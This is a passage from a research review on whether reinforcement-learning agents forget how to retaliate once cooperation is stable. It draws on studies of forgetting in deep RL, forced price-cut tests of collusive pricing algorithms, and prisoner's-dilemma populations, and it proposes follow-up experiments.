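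A simpler change, advantage clipping, raised it from 15.7 to 27.1. The learner ignores any experience that turned out worse than expected, so no update directly makes an action less likely. In the logistic example, nearly all of the drift away from retaliation came from the rare rounds in which the agent defected and earned less. Clipping would remove those updates, slowing the drift about fifty-fold once the agent cooperates 98% of the time. But it would also make the agent slow to learn from being exploited.

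Scheller and colleagues counted how often agents completed the later steps in normal play. They did not place agents at those steps, so their counts are less direct evidence of forgetting than the Room 7 tests.

A more recent comparison, *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found forgetting in all three types of agent it tested when tasks changed, including one that learned a model of its environment. The paper suggests that the model can carry over from task to task while the policy remains specific to the current one. If so, an agent could forget how to respond to its partner while still predicting the partner's behavior correctly. Training on a mixture of the tasks supported the idea that a large enough replay buffer can preserve all of the policies.

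### Measuring interference directly

The experiments described so far infer interference from a loss of skill. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) measured it within single games. They divided each game into segments by the player's score, trained a network on one segment at a time, and tracked its prediction errors in the others.

The results differed sharply between games. In Pong, training on one segment generally reduced the errors in all the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in the other four. Qbert was mostly like Pong. In Breakout, training on later segments interfered more with earlier ones than the reverse.

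Training in one part of a game can therefore help or harm performance in another, even with the same learning method. Nobody can tell in advance whether it would help or harm retaliation in a given network, but the measurement would be easy to repeat in the prisoner's dilemma. An experimenter could train a network on CC alone and track its errors in CD, DC and DD. The experimenter should also record the network's preferred actions, since an estimate can get worse without changing which action ranks highest.

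Fedus and colleagues also tested whether interference limits what agents can learn. They trained a second network starting only from the point in a game where the original agent had achieved its highest score. The two networks shared no parameters, so training the second could not damage the first one's play. With Rainbow, an improved version of the deep Q-network, this raised scores by a median of 25% across the Atari games, while training the original agent for twice as long raised them by only 3.3%. The second network also had more practice in the later part of the game, because all its episodes started there, so interference may not account for the whole difference.

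Replay buffers did not prevent the interference in these experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, prioritized sampling sometimes led the learner to train almost entirely on the latest segment it had reached.

### Preferred actions that keep changing

Interference can also change what an agent does without making it noticeably better or worse. As mentioned earlier, a single update changes a deep Q-network's preferred action in about 10% of states. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* reports an informal survey of more than 50 practitioners, whose median guess was that this much change would take 1,000 updates. Even late in training, when scores had stopped changing, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states.

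Changes in the training data do not seem to be the main reason the agent's preferred actions keep changing. When the researchers held the data constant after 50 million frames and continued training, the preferred actions changed just as rapidly. The only change that made a large difference was to stop training the deep network and train only a linear layer. The constant-data result matters for cooperators because it means an agent's behaviour can keep changing even when its experience no longer does.

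These figures describe states drawn from the replay buffer, which the agent may still train on, so they do not show how preferences change in states that have left the buffer. Most of the changes are also not forgetting in the usual sense, since an action that stops being preferred after one update can become preferred again a few updates later.

This makes forced-deviation tests harder to interpret. Suppose an agent's preferred response to defection switches with probability 5% at each update, in either direction. The correlation between its responses at two checkpoints n updates apart is then 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.12 after 20 updates and 0.005 after 50. Finding retaliation at one checkpoint and none at the next would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting loss. Testing several neighbouring checkpoints at each stage of training would show whether the agent had stopped retaliating or was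 switching back and forth.

Retaliation may be more stable than this if it yields clearly more reward than the alternative. In the Atari experiments, a learning method that widened the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions substantially reduced the switching.

The switching might even help to preserve retaliation. Many of the Atari agents still learned well when the researchers turned off random exploration, because changes in preference made them try different actions anyway. In most games, performance collapsed only when the researchers also removed much of this switching. A deep Q-learner could therefore keep defecting occasionally after its exploration schedule ends, which would give its partner some practice at retaliating. The earlier calculations of how many accidental defections remain don't include these extra defections.

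Tang and Berseth describe how such changes can build on each other. An update on one batch alters the value estimates for states outside it, which can change the preferred actions there. This changes the values that the network is learning to predict. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) proposes measuring how settled training is by the rate at which a policy's actions change, and describes the data late in training as nearly stationary. For cooperators, that would be when defections have almost disappeared. Measuring the rate separately for stored post-defection states would show whether the response to defection was as settled as the rest of the policy.

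### How much carries over to retaliation

One uncertainty is how similar a network's representations of cooperation and defection are. Wołczyk and colleagues tested the effect of similarity by having the robot arm do its two familiar tasks twice, first with a constant added to all its sensor readings and then with normal readings. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting of the normal version, a shift of 0.1 caused some, and a shift of 1 or more caused complete forgetting. They consider this only initial evidence, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the relation between task similarity and forgetting as still unquantified in reinforcement learning.

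An agent can lose the habit of retaliating even if the two situations look alike. The robot needed the same movements with shifted readings as with normal ones, so it practised the old skill while training on nearly identical states. But retaliation requires the opposite action from cooperation. CC and CD differ only in the partner's last move, and if a network barely distinguishes them, practising cooperation in CC also trains it to cooperate in CD. This could be worse in games that agents see as images, where a defection might alter only a few pixels.

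Some of these skills are also more fragile than retaliation. If a task requires 200 correct moves in a row, an agent that gets each move right 99% of the time completes it only 13% of the time. The robot's success rate could fall to zero while much of its policy was still intact. In the prisoner's dilemma, retaliation is a single choice between two actions, so the same amount of interference might leave it unchanged.

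The robot and the Montezuma's Revenge agent were also learning unfamiliar near tasks, which requires large changes to the network. Two agents that already cooperate reliably have much less left to learn, so I expect any forgetting to be slower.

Finally, Room 7 stays the same, so the skills that worked there before will work again, but a partner may have changed since it last defected. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retention methods can do harm if the original policy was poor, because they prevent the agent from improving on it. A policy that was originally good can also become poor when the partner changes. For example, an agent that learned to punish a persistent defector would do better to forgive a Tit-for-Tat player's occasional mistake, but a method that preserved its old response would prevent it from learning to do so.

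## Pricing algorithms tested with forced price cuts

Economists test whether pricing algorithms collude by forcing one to cut its price and observing how the others respond. Unlike the single-agent studies, these experiments include a partner, and they cover both neural networks and lookup tables in nearly the same simulated market. Lookup-table agents cannot suffer interference, so their results show how agents respond to a price cut when forgetting is impossible.

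### Two sellers and a price cut

Most of the experiments use a market designed by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar products, and each sets its price for the period without knowing what the other will charge. Each unit costs a firm 1 to supply. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

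and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. The 1 in the brackets represents customers who buy from neither firm.

At the competitive price of about 1.47, neither firm can earn more by changing its own price, and each earns 0.223 per period. If both charge 1.925, the price that maximizes their combined profit, each earns 0.337. But a firm whose rival charges 1.925 can earn 0.412 in that period by undercutting to about 1.66, which leaves the rival with 0.201. These four profits have the same order as the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. Keeping prices high is therefore cooperation between the firms, although their customers pay more. Undercutting is defection, and a firm retaliates if it responds to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price.

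High prices alone don't show that two sellers would retaliate against a price cut, because both may have failed to learn that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning agents chose how much to produce. The agents restricted output, which raises prices, and they restricted it even more when they had no memory and no concern for future profits. Such agents can't notice a defection or be deterred by punishment, so something else must have kept prices up.

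Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment directly. Each firm's price was set by a Q-learning agent, which chose among 15 prices ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each agent remembered both firms' prices from the previous period, so its lookup table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. Exploration declined exponentially, and training ended once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Across 1,000 pairs of agents, the average profit was 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

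They then stopped the agents from learning further, forced one of them to make the most profitable one-period price cut, and let both follow their learned policies from the next period on. The rival cut its price too. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lowered the discounted profit of the agent that made it, and the average loss was 3–4%. Cuts lasting five periods produced a similar pattern.

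Training ended only after the agents' responses in all 225 states, including those that follow a price cut, had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. The agents therefore did not forget how to respond to defection during that time, even though exploration had almost stopped. This is expected of a lookup table, but a neural network might not have met the same condition.

### Frick's neural agents

Frick put neural networks into this market and let them choose any price in the range. They learn by soft actor-critic, an off-policy actor-critic method. The policy sets an average price and a spread around it, and the agent draws its price from that distribution. The method requires the agent to keep its prices somewhat random on average, but lets it explore less in states where one price is clearly best.

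He trained 100 pairs for 50,000 periods each. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose, and final profits averaged about 30% of the way to the monopoly level. At five points in training he froze both agents and forced each in turn to undercut for one period. The table gives the share of these deviations that were unprofitable, with its 95% confidence interval, and the median gain from deviating.

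| Period | Deviations that did not pay | Confidence interval | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% | 35–49% | 0.0012% |
| 20,000 | 32% | 26–39% | 0.0042% |
| 30,000 | 29% | 23–36% | 0.0071% |
| 40,000 | 31% | 24–38% | 0.0059% |
| 50,000 | 36% | 30–43% | 0.0029% |

The early fall from 41% to 29% probably doesn't reflect a loss of retaliation. At period 10,000 prices were still close to competitive, so there was little to gain by undercutting even if the rival didn't respond. Once prices rose, there was more to gain, and the rival had to punish undercutting to make it unprofitable. The later rise from 29% to 36% fits agents learning to punish undercutting, although the two confidence intervals overlap.

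The percentages also measure deterrence, which differs slightly from retaliation. A typical deviation gained or lost only a few thousandths of a percent, so a tiny change in the rival's response could make an unprofitable deviation profitable, or the reverse. In about 20% of the simulations where deviating was profitable, the rival still punished, but too weakly to deter. With these included, roughly half of the agents retaliated at the end. Because the figures pool all the pairs, they would not change if ten pairs learned to punish while ten others stopped.

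In the pairs where undercutting was unprofitable, the rival punished the cut for one period, and then both agents raised their prices step by step. In one pair that Frick examined closely, prices returned to their old level after a small cut but settled near the competitive price after a large one. Of the price cuts that were unprofitable for one period, 83% were still unprofitable when repeated for five.

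Frick remarks that agents keep their punishments until identical experiences have filled the replay buffer. This is the most direct observation of retaliation wearing away under stable cooperation, but he gives it only one sentence. It refers to simulations longer than 50,000 periods, for which he doesn't report a curve, the number of runs, or how many pairs lost their punishments.

The loss could not appear in his main results because the buffer holds 100,000 periods, twice the length of those runs. At period 50,000 it still contains every price the agents have charged, including the random ones at the start and the low ones from the competitive phase. If a pair settled on high prices at period 50,000, the last earlier record would not leave the buffer until period 150,000.

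The timing suggests that the agents forgot how to punish price cuts rather than learned not to. If punishing had become unprofitable, they would have had the best chance to learn this while the buffer still held plenty of price cuts. They stopped punishing only after those records had gone, which suggests that training on other states changed their response. The remaining records can't literally be "identical", though, because the agents always keep some randomness in their prices. A buffer full of stable cooperation would contain many tiny cuts and few or no large ones, so agents might forget how to respond to a large cut while still adjusting to small ones.

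Frick has published his code, so other researchers could test whether agents stop punishing price cuts because old records leave the buffer. They could take the pairs that punish at period 50,000, continue training them with buffers of 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 periods, and repeat the forced cut every 10,000 periods. If this explanation is right, the pairs should begin to lose the habit at around period 100,000, 150,000 and 250,000 respectively. All three versions would need to start from the same saved agents, since buffer size also affects whether agents learn to keep prices high.

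Frick also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), the on-policy method from the four-room example in the previous section. PPO brought profits more than 80% of the way to the monopoly level in around 5,000 periods, much further than soft actor-critic did, but its agents charged high prices whatever their rival charged. He attributes this to on-policy methods generalizing less well. PPO also has no replay buffer, so its agents should lose retaliation fastest. But there are no tests from earlier in training, so these agents may equally well never have learned to retaliate.

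### Neural agents that kept meeting deviations

Two other studies tested neural agents after long training. In both, deviations became rarer but did not stop, so neither study reproduces the conditions Frick describes.

*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) models two airlines selling seats on the same route. Each episode has 20 periods, and each airline starts with a fixed number of seats. Deep Q-networks raised their prices gradually during the episode and undercut each other only near the end, even though in theory a fixed number of periods rules out collusion. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last period, so both airlines should cut prices then. They then have nothing to lose by cutting in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

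When the researchers forced one of these agents to cut its price early or midway through an episode, the rival retaliated only weakly. The agent that cut its price broke even, and the rival lost 0.2% of its profit over the episode. Averaged over 100 trained pairs, an agent's learned policy always set a lower price after its rival had cut, and it lowered the price more sharply near the end of the episode. Agents reacted more strongly to a forced cut when the number of seats was unlimited.

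This experiment is a poor test of forgetting because the agents kept encountering price cuts. Training lasted a million periods, and the replay buffer held the latest 200,000. Exploration fell from 3.5% to 1.5% over that final stretch, so the buffer ended up with about 4,700 random prices by the rival, or around 310 for each of the 15 available prices. The agents also undercut each other at the end of each episode, even when they weren't exploring. Weak retaliation here must have some other cause, such as the limited stock or the short episodes.

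Friedrich and colleagues also found that agents with larger buffers colluded more. They suggest that an agent with a large buffer is less likely to draw a single recent deviation for its next update, and so less likely to change its policy in response. A large buffer may help cooperation first by slowing an agent's reaction to accidents, and later by preserving a record of those accidents and of old punishments. The researchers compared price levels across buffer sizes, which doesn't show whether larger buffers also strengthened retaliation.

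PPO agents trained in the same market kept prices higher than the deep Q-networks did but punished deviations only weakly, much like the PPO agents Frick tried.

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* reports the opposite for PPO. Two traders must each sell 100 units of the same asset within ten periods, and every sale lowers the price for both. Both do better if they sell at a steady pace, but each can gain by selling early, before the other's sales lower the price. Each agent uses a transformer network to process past prices and its own past trades. After training ten pairs, the researchers trained a new agent against the pairs' average selling schedule, held fixed, to find a profitable deviation. They then forced one of the original traders to make the first trade of that deviation.

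The other trader responded by selling faster over the next four periods. In all 10,000 test cases, the deviating trader lost more from this response than it had gained by deviating. On average, the punishing trader earned about as much as if it had kept to its usual schedule, so it had little incentive to stop punishing. It still had some incentive, because nearby schedules would have earned it slightly more while hurting the other trader less.

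The researchers also counted how often the same deviation occurred unforced during training. It became more common until around episode 18,000 of 40,000 and then declined, as did the number of deviations followed by extra selling. They interpret the decline as successful deterrence. If they are right, the learner kept its habit of retaliating after the deviations that had maintained it became rare, even without a replay buffer. This is the best evidence in these studies against rapid forgetting.

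This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The count includes only first trades within 0.01 units of the tested one, and the training schedule steadily reduced the random noise in the agents' trades over the first 30,000 episodes. Few trades land in such a narrow window when the noise is high, because they are widely spread, or when it is very low, because nearly all of them stay close to the usual trade. If the usual trade lies a fixed distance from the window, matches are most common when the standard deviation of the noise equals that distance. Shrinking noise could therefore produce the same rise and fall even if the agents never punished each other.

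The agents also had little time to forget how to retaliate. They updated their networks once every 200 episodes, so only 110 rounds of updates followed the peak, and the learning rate kept falling. The noise never disappeared, so each trader kept practicing its response to small deviations. Comparing how strongly saved agents from episode 18,000 and the final agents punish deviations would show whether retaliation had begun to weaken.

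| Agents | Old experience available at the end | Deviations late in training | Response to a forced deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, lookup table | None, but unused entries don't change | Almost none | Strong |
| Frick, soft actor-critic | Everything since the start | Continuing, from random pricing | About half punish, 36% enough to deter |
| Friedrich and colleagues, deep Q-network | Latest fifth of training | Random prices 1.5% of the time, plus undercutting at the end of episodes | Weak |
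| *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, PPO | None | Rarer than at the peak, noise never off | Deters in every test |

In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Sivachandran and Paleja reduced collusion by training pricing agents on invented records of deviations that went unpunished and by penalizing the agents for changing their behaviour in response to past events. The agents then retaliated less strongly in forced-deviation tests. Because the researchers combined the two measures, the result does not isolate the effect of the records. The change also came from deliberate training, so it is closer to unlearning than to forgetting.

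### What the lookup-table agents had learned

An agent can stop retaliating only if it has learned to retaliate, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso doubt that the lookup-table agents ever did. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents for two million periods each and examined the frozen tables. Their first results matched the original ones. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut lost money in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%). On average, the agent forced to cut its price gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards.

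The researchers then calculated the most profitable way for an agent to deviate against a frozen rival. They could work this out exactly because a frozen rival follows a fixed rule with 225 states. The best sequence of prices earned 17.5% more on average than the agent's own policy. Both agents were already playing the best reply to each other in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

The one-period test misses these gains because the deviating agent returns to its learned policy right after the cut, which helps prolong the price war that follows. An agent following the best plan also chooses its later prices with the rival's reactions in mind, and can exploit any state in which the rival responds badly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices lasted because the agents never tried such plans during training.

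Three further tests suggest that the agents had not learned to punish defection as such.

- *Raising a price.* When the researchers forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average. An earlier study by Epivent and Lambin had found the same. A strategy can legitimately punish any departure from the agreed price, but treating a more cooperative price like an undercut is odd if the purpose is to deter undercutting.
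- *A rival that really punishes.* Faced with a scripted grim-trigger opponent, 77% of the agents undercut it within four periods. They had no general expectation that defecting leads to punishment.
- *A new partner.* The researchers paired each agent with one from a different training run and kept learning switched off. The average price had been 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and it fell to 13%, a loss of 80%.

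These agents' responses worked only with the partner they had trained with. Pairing an early copy of one agent with a late copy of another could therefore make cooperation collapse even if neither had forgotten anything. A test for forgetting that uses saved copies should take both agents from the same point in the same training run.

Calvano and colleagues had also given trained agents new partners, but with learning switched on. Profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the way to the monopoly level, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. A new partner forces both agents into states they have long avoided, which gives them a chance to relearn.

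The return to high prices after a forced cut is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two frozen lookup-table agents always make the same moves from the same state, and there are only 225 states, so any pair must eventually settle into a repeating sequence of prices. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every starting state led to the same final prices, so these pairs would return to them after any price cut. Training made the return faster and more reliable, but even pairs of agents with randomly filled tables returned to their starting prices in 70% of tests, taking about 14 periods compared with 5 for trained pairs.

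The agents' small tables can hold a punishing strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso hand-wrote two into tables of the same size, one that punishes for as long as the undercutting lasts and one that punishes forever, and both worked as intended. They attribute the agents' failure to punish to a lack of practice outside their usual prices. When they offered agents 200 possible prices in the same range, which spreads the same amount of exploration over far more states, average prices fell from 64% of the way to the monopoly price to 23%.

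Unlike Calvano and colleagues, they trained most of their pairs for a fixed time and restarted play from a random state every 10,000 periods. As a check, they trained five pairs under the original rules. One-period cuts lost money in all five, but the best plan still gained 10.4%. This small sample suggests that more thorough training narrows the gap without closing it.

### The case for genuine punishment

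Calvano and colleagues interpret the price war as a learned punishment. Their best evidence comes from changing the incentives. When they made the agents short-sighted, by lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the agents' profit gains fell from 85% to 16% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Agents without memory also earned little more than the competitive profit. A mere failure to learn would not obviously explain why high prices depend on patience and memory.

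They also calculated how much the agents lost by not playing the best reply at their usual prices. The average loss was 0.2%, and in about half of the pairs neither agent lost anything. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe this calculation allows only a single price change before the agent returns to its own policy, which would explain why they found much larger gains from a full plan. Both groups agree that the agents rarely play the best reply in all 225 states.

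A third argument is that prices "overshoot". After a small forced cut, both agents lower their prices further in the next period before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that punishment would explain this, but a drift back to the system's resting point after a disturbance would not. They also found a 76% correlation, across training settings, between how sharply the rival cut its price and how high profits were.

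*Algorithmic Collusion*, a later paper by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, reaffirms that agents which explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. It contrasts them with agents that explore mechanically, for instance because optimistic starting values make them try each price in turn.

The evidence from patience and memory is hard to dismiss, but overshooting could also be explained by how Calvano and colleagues filled the tables before training. Each entry held the profit the agent would earn if its rival always chose prices at random. Of the 15 available prices, 1.58 is the most profitable against such a rival, so an untrained agent prefers it in every state.

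Suppose that two agents learn to charge 1.78 and leave the rest of their tables as they were. If one of them cuts its price slightly, to 1.74, the pair enters an unfamiliar state and both agents charge 1.58. This is lower than the original cut, although neither agent has learned to punish. A larger cut or a price rise would produce the same response. In the actual experiment, agents that had been charging 1.78 responded to cuts of any size with an average price of about 1.54.

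This could also explain part of the 76% correlation. If agents return to roughly the same low price after any disturbance, those that had been charging more cut their prices by more, and they also earn higher profits.

Calvano and colleagues estimate that random exploration alone updates each entry in an agent's table about 20 times, which leaves the starting value with a weight of only 3%. But under their exploration schedule, nine-tenths of the updates that depend entirely on chance happen in the first 190,000 periods, when agents still choose nearly half or more of their prices at random. Frick points out that an agent cannot learn to collude from a rival that prices at random, because the best reply to random prices does not depend on the threat of punishment. Those early updates would therefore tend to reinforce a low price. Individual tables look erratic, but Calvano and colleagues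 note that the average response over many sessions is almost flat and fairly competitive.

The states that follow a single price cut, which the standard test uses, are an exception. Once both agents have settled on high prices, one random price is enough to reach such a state, and the responding agent then practises its preferred response. If that response were costly, its estimated value would fall and the agent would eventually switch to another price. The reaction to a one-period cut is therefore probably the best-trained part of an agent's behaviour away from its usual prices. The plans that gain 17.5% can lead into states where the rival has had much less practice.

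Both readings may therefore be partly right. Most of the low prices in a table may be left over from early training, while later accidents adjusted the few that matter for a one-period cut. An experimenter could test this by starting the tables with values that favour a high price in every state. If agents still responded to undercutting with low prices after training, they must have learned to do so. Calvano and colleagues tried several other starting values, and profits always stayed well above 70% of the way to the monopoly level, but profits alone don't show how the agents respond to a cut.

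### What a table keeps and a network may lose

Lookup-table agents, Frick's networks and the deep Q-networks of Friedrich and colleagues all went through a competitive phase before raising their prices. This suggests how retaliation could appear and then fade in pricing agents, even if no agent learned it as retaliation.

During the competitive phase, an agent learns to charge a low price in almost every state. When the pair moves to high prices, a lookup-table agent updates only the entries for the states it visits. The old low prices remain in the other states, so the agent still punishes a rival that undercuts. With a neural network, learning to charge more at the usual prices can also raise the price the agent would charge after a rival's cut. If this effect spreads far enough, the agent ends up charging a high price whatever its rival does, as Frick's PPO agents did. A replay buffer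 would slow the spread for as long as it contained data from the competitive phase, which fits Frick's remark about soft actor-critic.

None of the pricing experiments tests this whole sequence. A full test would force price cuts and price rises at many points in training, in both a network and a lookup table. If a network's low prices are left over from competition, it should at first respond to cuts and rises alike, and the two responses should weaken together as high prices spread. If it has learned to punish undercutting specifically, it should respond more strongly to cuts, and continued accidents should maintain that response.

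## Which strategies survive in populations of learning agents

Most of the pricing experiments test pairs of agents at the end of training, and strategies are hard to classify in a market with fifteen prices. In the prisoner's dilemma, researchers can classify every agent in a population and count the strategies as training proceeds. If stable cooperation made agents lose the habit of retaliating, Always-Cooperate should gradually replace Tit-for-Tat.

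### Tit-for-Tat under constant exploration

Anastassacos and colleagues trained populations of 20 agents. In each round, every agent chose a partner, who could not refuse, and the two played the prisoner's dilemma once. Each agent had one network for choosing partners and another for playing. The playing network's only input was the partner's most recent move, so an agent could follow only four strategies: Always-Cooperate, Always-Defect, Tit-for-Tat, or the reverse of Tit-for-Tat. The partner may have made that move against a different agent, so an agent playing Tit-for-Tat also punished defections against third parties.

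Agents paired at random soon all learned to defect. When agents could choose their partners, the population went through four phases.

| Episodes (approximate) | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Up to 2,500 | Nearly all learned to defect |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | They learned to choose partners who had just cooperated, and exploited them |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | They began to retaliate, and mutual cooperation overtook exploitation around episode 10,000 |
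| After 15,000 | Most games ended in mutual cooperation, and Tit-for-Tat was the most common strategy |

Tit-for-Tat was still at its peak in the last phase. The number of unconditional cooperators stayed fairly steady from the second phase on, rising a little as Always-Defect declined. The researchers emptied the replay buffers after every episode, so the agents could not have kept retaliating by replaying old defections.

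They did not need to, because new defections kept occurring. Agents explored 5% of the time throughout, and Tit-for-Tat players pass defections on. An agent that punishes a defector has itself defected, so its next partner may punish it. Suppose agents met at random and 5% of their moves were random. If everyone played Tit-for-Tat, half of all moves would eventually be defections. If 30% played Always-Cooperate and so passed nothing on, about 7% would be. An agent that chooses cooperative partners faces even fewer defections, but an agent that cannot refuse still has to play whoever picks it.

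Always-Cooperate earned the most in the third phase, yet few agents switched to it. The agents learned only from their own rewards and did not copy the highest earners, so a Tit-for-Tat player could discover the benefit of forgiveness only by exploring after a defection. The player loses a point immediately by forgiving and benefits later, when other agents choose it as a partner more often. Some of the Always-Cooperate players' lead may also have come from playing more games. That advantage probably shrank in the last phase, when Tit-for-Tat players became popular partners too.

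Anastassacos and colleagues also varied the exploration rate. With more exploration, the population went through the phases faster but ended up less cooperative. With too little, it never reached cooperation, even in twice as many episodes. The agents therefore need accidental defections to learn to cooperate, so an experimenter can't remove them from the start to see whether retaliation fades.

### A lasting mixture of forgivers and retaliators

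*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) describes an experiment with 20 agents that knew nothing about a new partner. After each round, either agent could leave, and both then got a random new partner. The agents used lookup tables with separate entries for the first round with a partner and for later rounds. The payoff for exploiting a cooperator was 5 instead of 4, and the other payoffs were the usual 3, 1 and 0.

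Cooperation reached about 75% after five million episodes and stayed near that level. Most agents defected in their first round with a new partner, then played either Always-Cooperate or Tit-for-Tat. About a quarter of the agents changed partners each round, so these opening defections probably account for much of the remaining defection.

They also explain why the mixture could last. When both partners open with defection, a Tit-for-Tat player defects again in the second round, while an unconditional cooperator cooperates. The table shows what an agent would earn if a partnership lasted all 20 rounds of an episode and neither side explored.

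| Agent's strategy after the first round | Partner plays Always-Cooperate | Partner plays Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always-Cooperate | 58 | 55 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 60 | 20 |

An agent gains 2 points by retaliating once against a forgiving partner before cooperating. But two Tit-for-Tat players keep defecting against each other until one of them explores or leaves. Each agent therefore does best by playing the strategy its partner isn't using, and reward alone can keep both strategies in the population.

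Because these agents learn with lookup tables, they could have lost the habit of retaliating only by unlearning it. They had many chances to do so, since they could compare retaliating with forgiving in every new partnership.

The strategy counts are a poor measure of how reliably each agent retaliated. Russell and colleagues classified agents by which action had the higher value in each state, but the agents chose their actions with probabilities that depended on the gap between the values. With a gap of 3 points in favour of retaliating, an agent would retaliate 95% of the time. With a gap of 0.1, it would retaliate only 52% of the time but still count as a Tit-for-Tat player. Retaliation could therefore decline substantially without changing the counts.

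When the researchers gave agents separate entries for the second round as well, most agents defected in the first two rounds and cooperated from the third. Mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes.

### Pairs that stop exploring

Exploration did die out in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, where Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of lookup-table agents that remembered one round, with 1,000 pairs for each combination of settings. Each player earned 25 for mutual defection and 32, 40 or 48 for mutual cooperation. If only one defected, it earned 50 and its partner earned 12. Training normally ended once neither agent had changed its preferred move in any state for 100 million rounds.

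Cooperative strategies were common only when the discount factor was at least 0.9 and the reward for mutual cooperation was 40 or 48. In those games, Tit-for-Tat made up 5–15% of the final strategies, however much the agents explored earlier in training. Pavlov became more common as exploration increased and eventually overtook every other strategy. Always-Defect levelled off at around 22%.

The alternating strategy from the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, which cooperates only after both players have defected, was also common. An agent following it would defect after a forced defection, but this isn't retaliation, because it would also have defected if its partner had cooperated.

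With a reward of 32, a discount factor of 0.95 and a lot of exploration, 92% of agents ended up always defecting. The agents were right to abandon Pavlov, because it cannot sustain cooperation in this game. Defecting once against a Pavlov partner earns 50 and then 25, worth 73.75 in total, while cooperating in both rounds is worth 62.4. Kasberger and colleagues find the result notable because they count Pavlov as an equilibrium there.

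When exploration stayed at 5% or more, the alternating strategy became less common, and Always-Cooperate and Pavlov took its place. This fits the earlier calculation that, when accidents happen, forgiveness does better against a Tit-for-Tat partner and punishment does better against a Pavlov partner.

Changing partners had a larger effect. When agents played in groups of ten and got a new partner after each game of random length, the alternating strategy disappeared. Cooperation stayed below 10% except in the two most favourable games, and where it occurred, most cooperators played grim trigger. This is probably because a new partner gives both players a fresh start. With a discount factor of 0.95, a game lasts 20 rounds on average, so an accidental defection ruins the rest of one game instead of all future play. Kasberger and colleagues caution that the groups also trained for longer, which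 may account for some of the difference.

An agent's label can fail to show how it would act in some states, even when there are only four. Some agents that Kasberger and colleagues counted as always defecting had a grim-trigger table, but they kept defecting because their training had ended outside mutual cooperation. Two of these agents starting from mutual cooperation would have cooperated until one of them defected.

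An earlier version of the paper, by Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024), includes a test that could also be used on networks. To tell Always-Cooperate from Tit-for-Tat, the researchers forced one agent to defy its own strategy in three randomly chosen rounds. They then used the other agent's moves to estimate how common each strategy was. These estimates closely matched the strategies they read directly from the tables. Three deviations reveal more than one would, because they can also put the pair into states such as mutual defection.

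Both versions report only the strategies at the end of training. They can't show whether agents that ended with Always-Cooperate had once retaliated.

### The missing experiment

Together, these studies cover three of the four combinations needed to find out whether stable cooperation causes forgetting.

| | Defections continue | Defections die out |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | Russell and colleagues: lasting mixture of Always-Cooperate and Tit-for-Tat | Kasberger and colleagues: final strategies only |
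| Neural networks | Anastassacos and colleagues: Tit-for-Tat most common | No strategy counts |

The empty cell matters most because interference affects only networks and should be clearest once defections have stopped. The closest thing to an observation for that cell is Frick's remark about his pricing agents.

An experimenter could fill the gap by extending the experiment of Anastassacos and colleagues. After episode 15,000, the experimenter would save the population, replace any remaining defectors with copies of cooperative agents, and switch off exploration. Every agent's last visible move would also have to be reset to cooperation, since Tit-for-Tat players would otherwise keep copying old defections. Training would then continue for at least as long again.

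Testing for retaliation would be unusually easy because the playing network's only input is its partner's last move. The experimenter could freeze a copy of the network, give it the input for a defection and read off the values of both actions. Repeating this every few hundred episodes would show whether the margin in favour of retaliating was shrinking, well before the agent's preferred action changed.

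These agents might be quite vulnerable to interference. With their discount factor of 0.99, earning 3 points per game forever is worth 300, while retaliating gains only 1 point in the current game. Suppose further training raised the value of cooperating with a cooperator from 280 to 300, and a tenth of that increase spilled over to cooperating with a defector. Those 2 points would be enough to reverse a 1-point preference for retaliation. But the network has separate inputs for cooperation and defection, which should limit how much the two states share.

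Three comparison runs would help to explain any loss.

- *Networks that keep exploring.* If they also stopped retaliating, the absence of defections could not be the main cause.
- *Lookup tables without exploration.* They should keep retaliating.
- *Networks that keep a replay buffer from the earlier phases.* They should lose retaliation later, or not at all if the buffer never discards the old records.

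At the end, the experimenter could add a few defectors to each population and measure how long the agents took to start retaliating again. Fast relearning would suggest that the networks still distinguished defection from cooperation, as in the worked example with an intact weight.

### When punishment is a separate action

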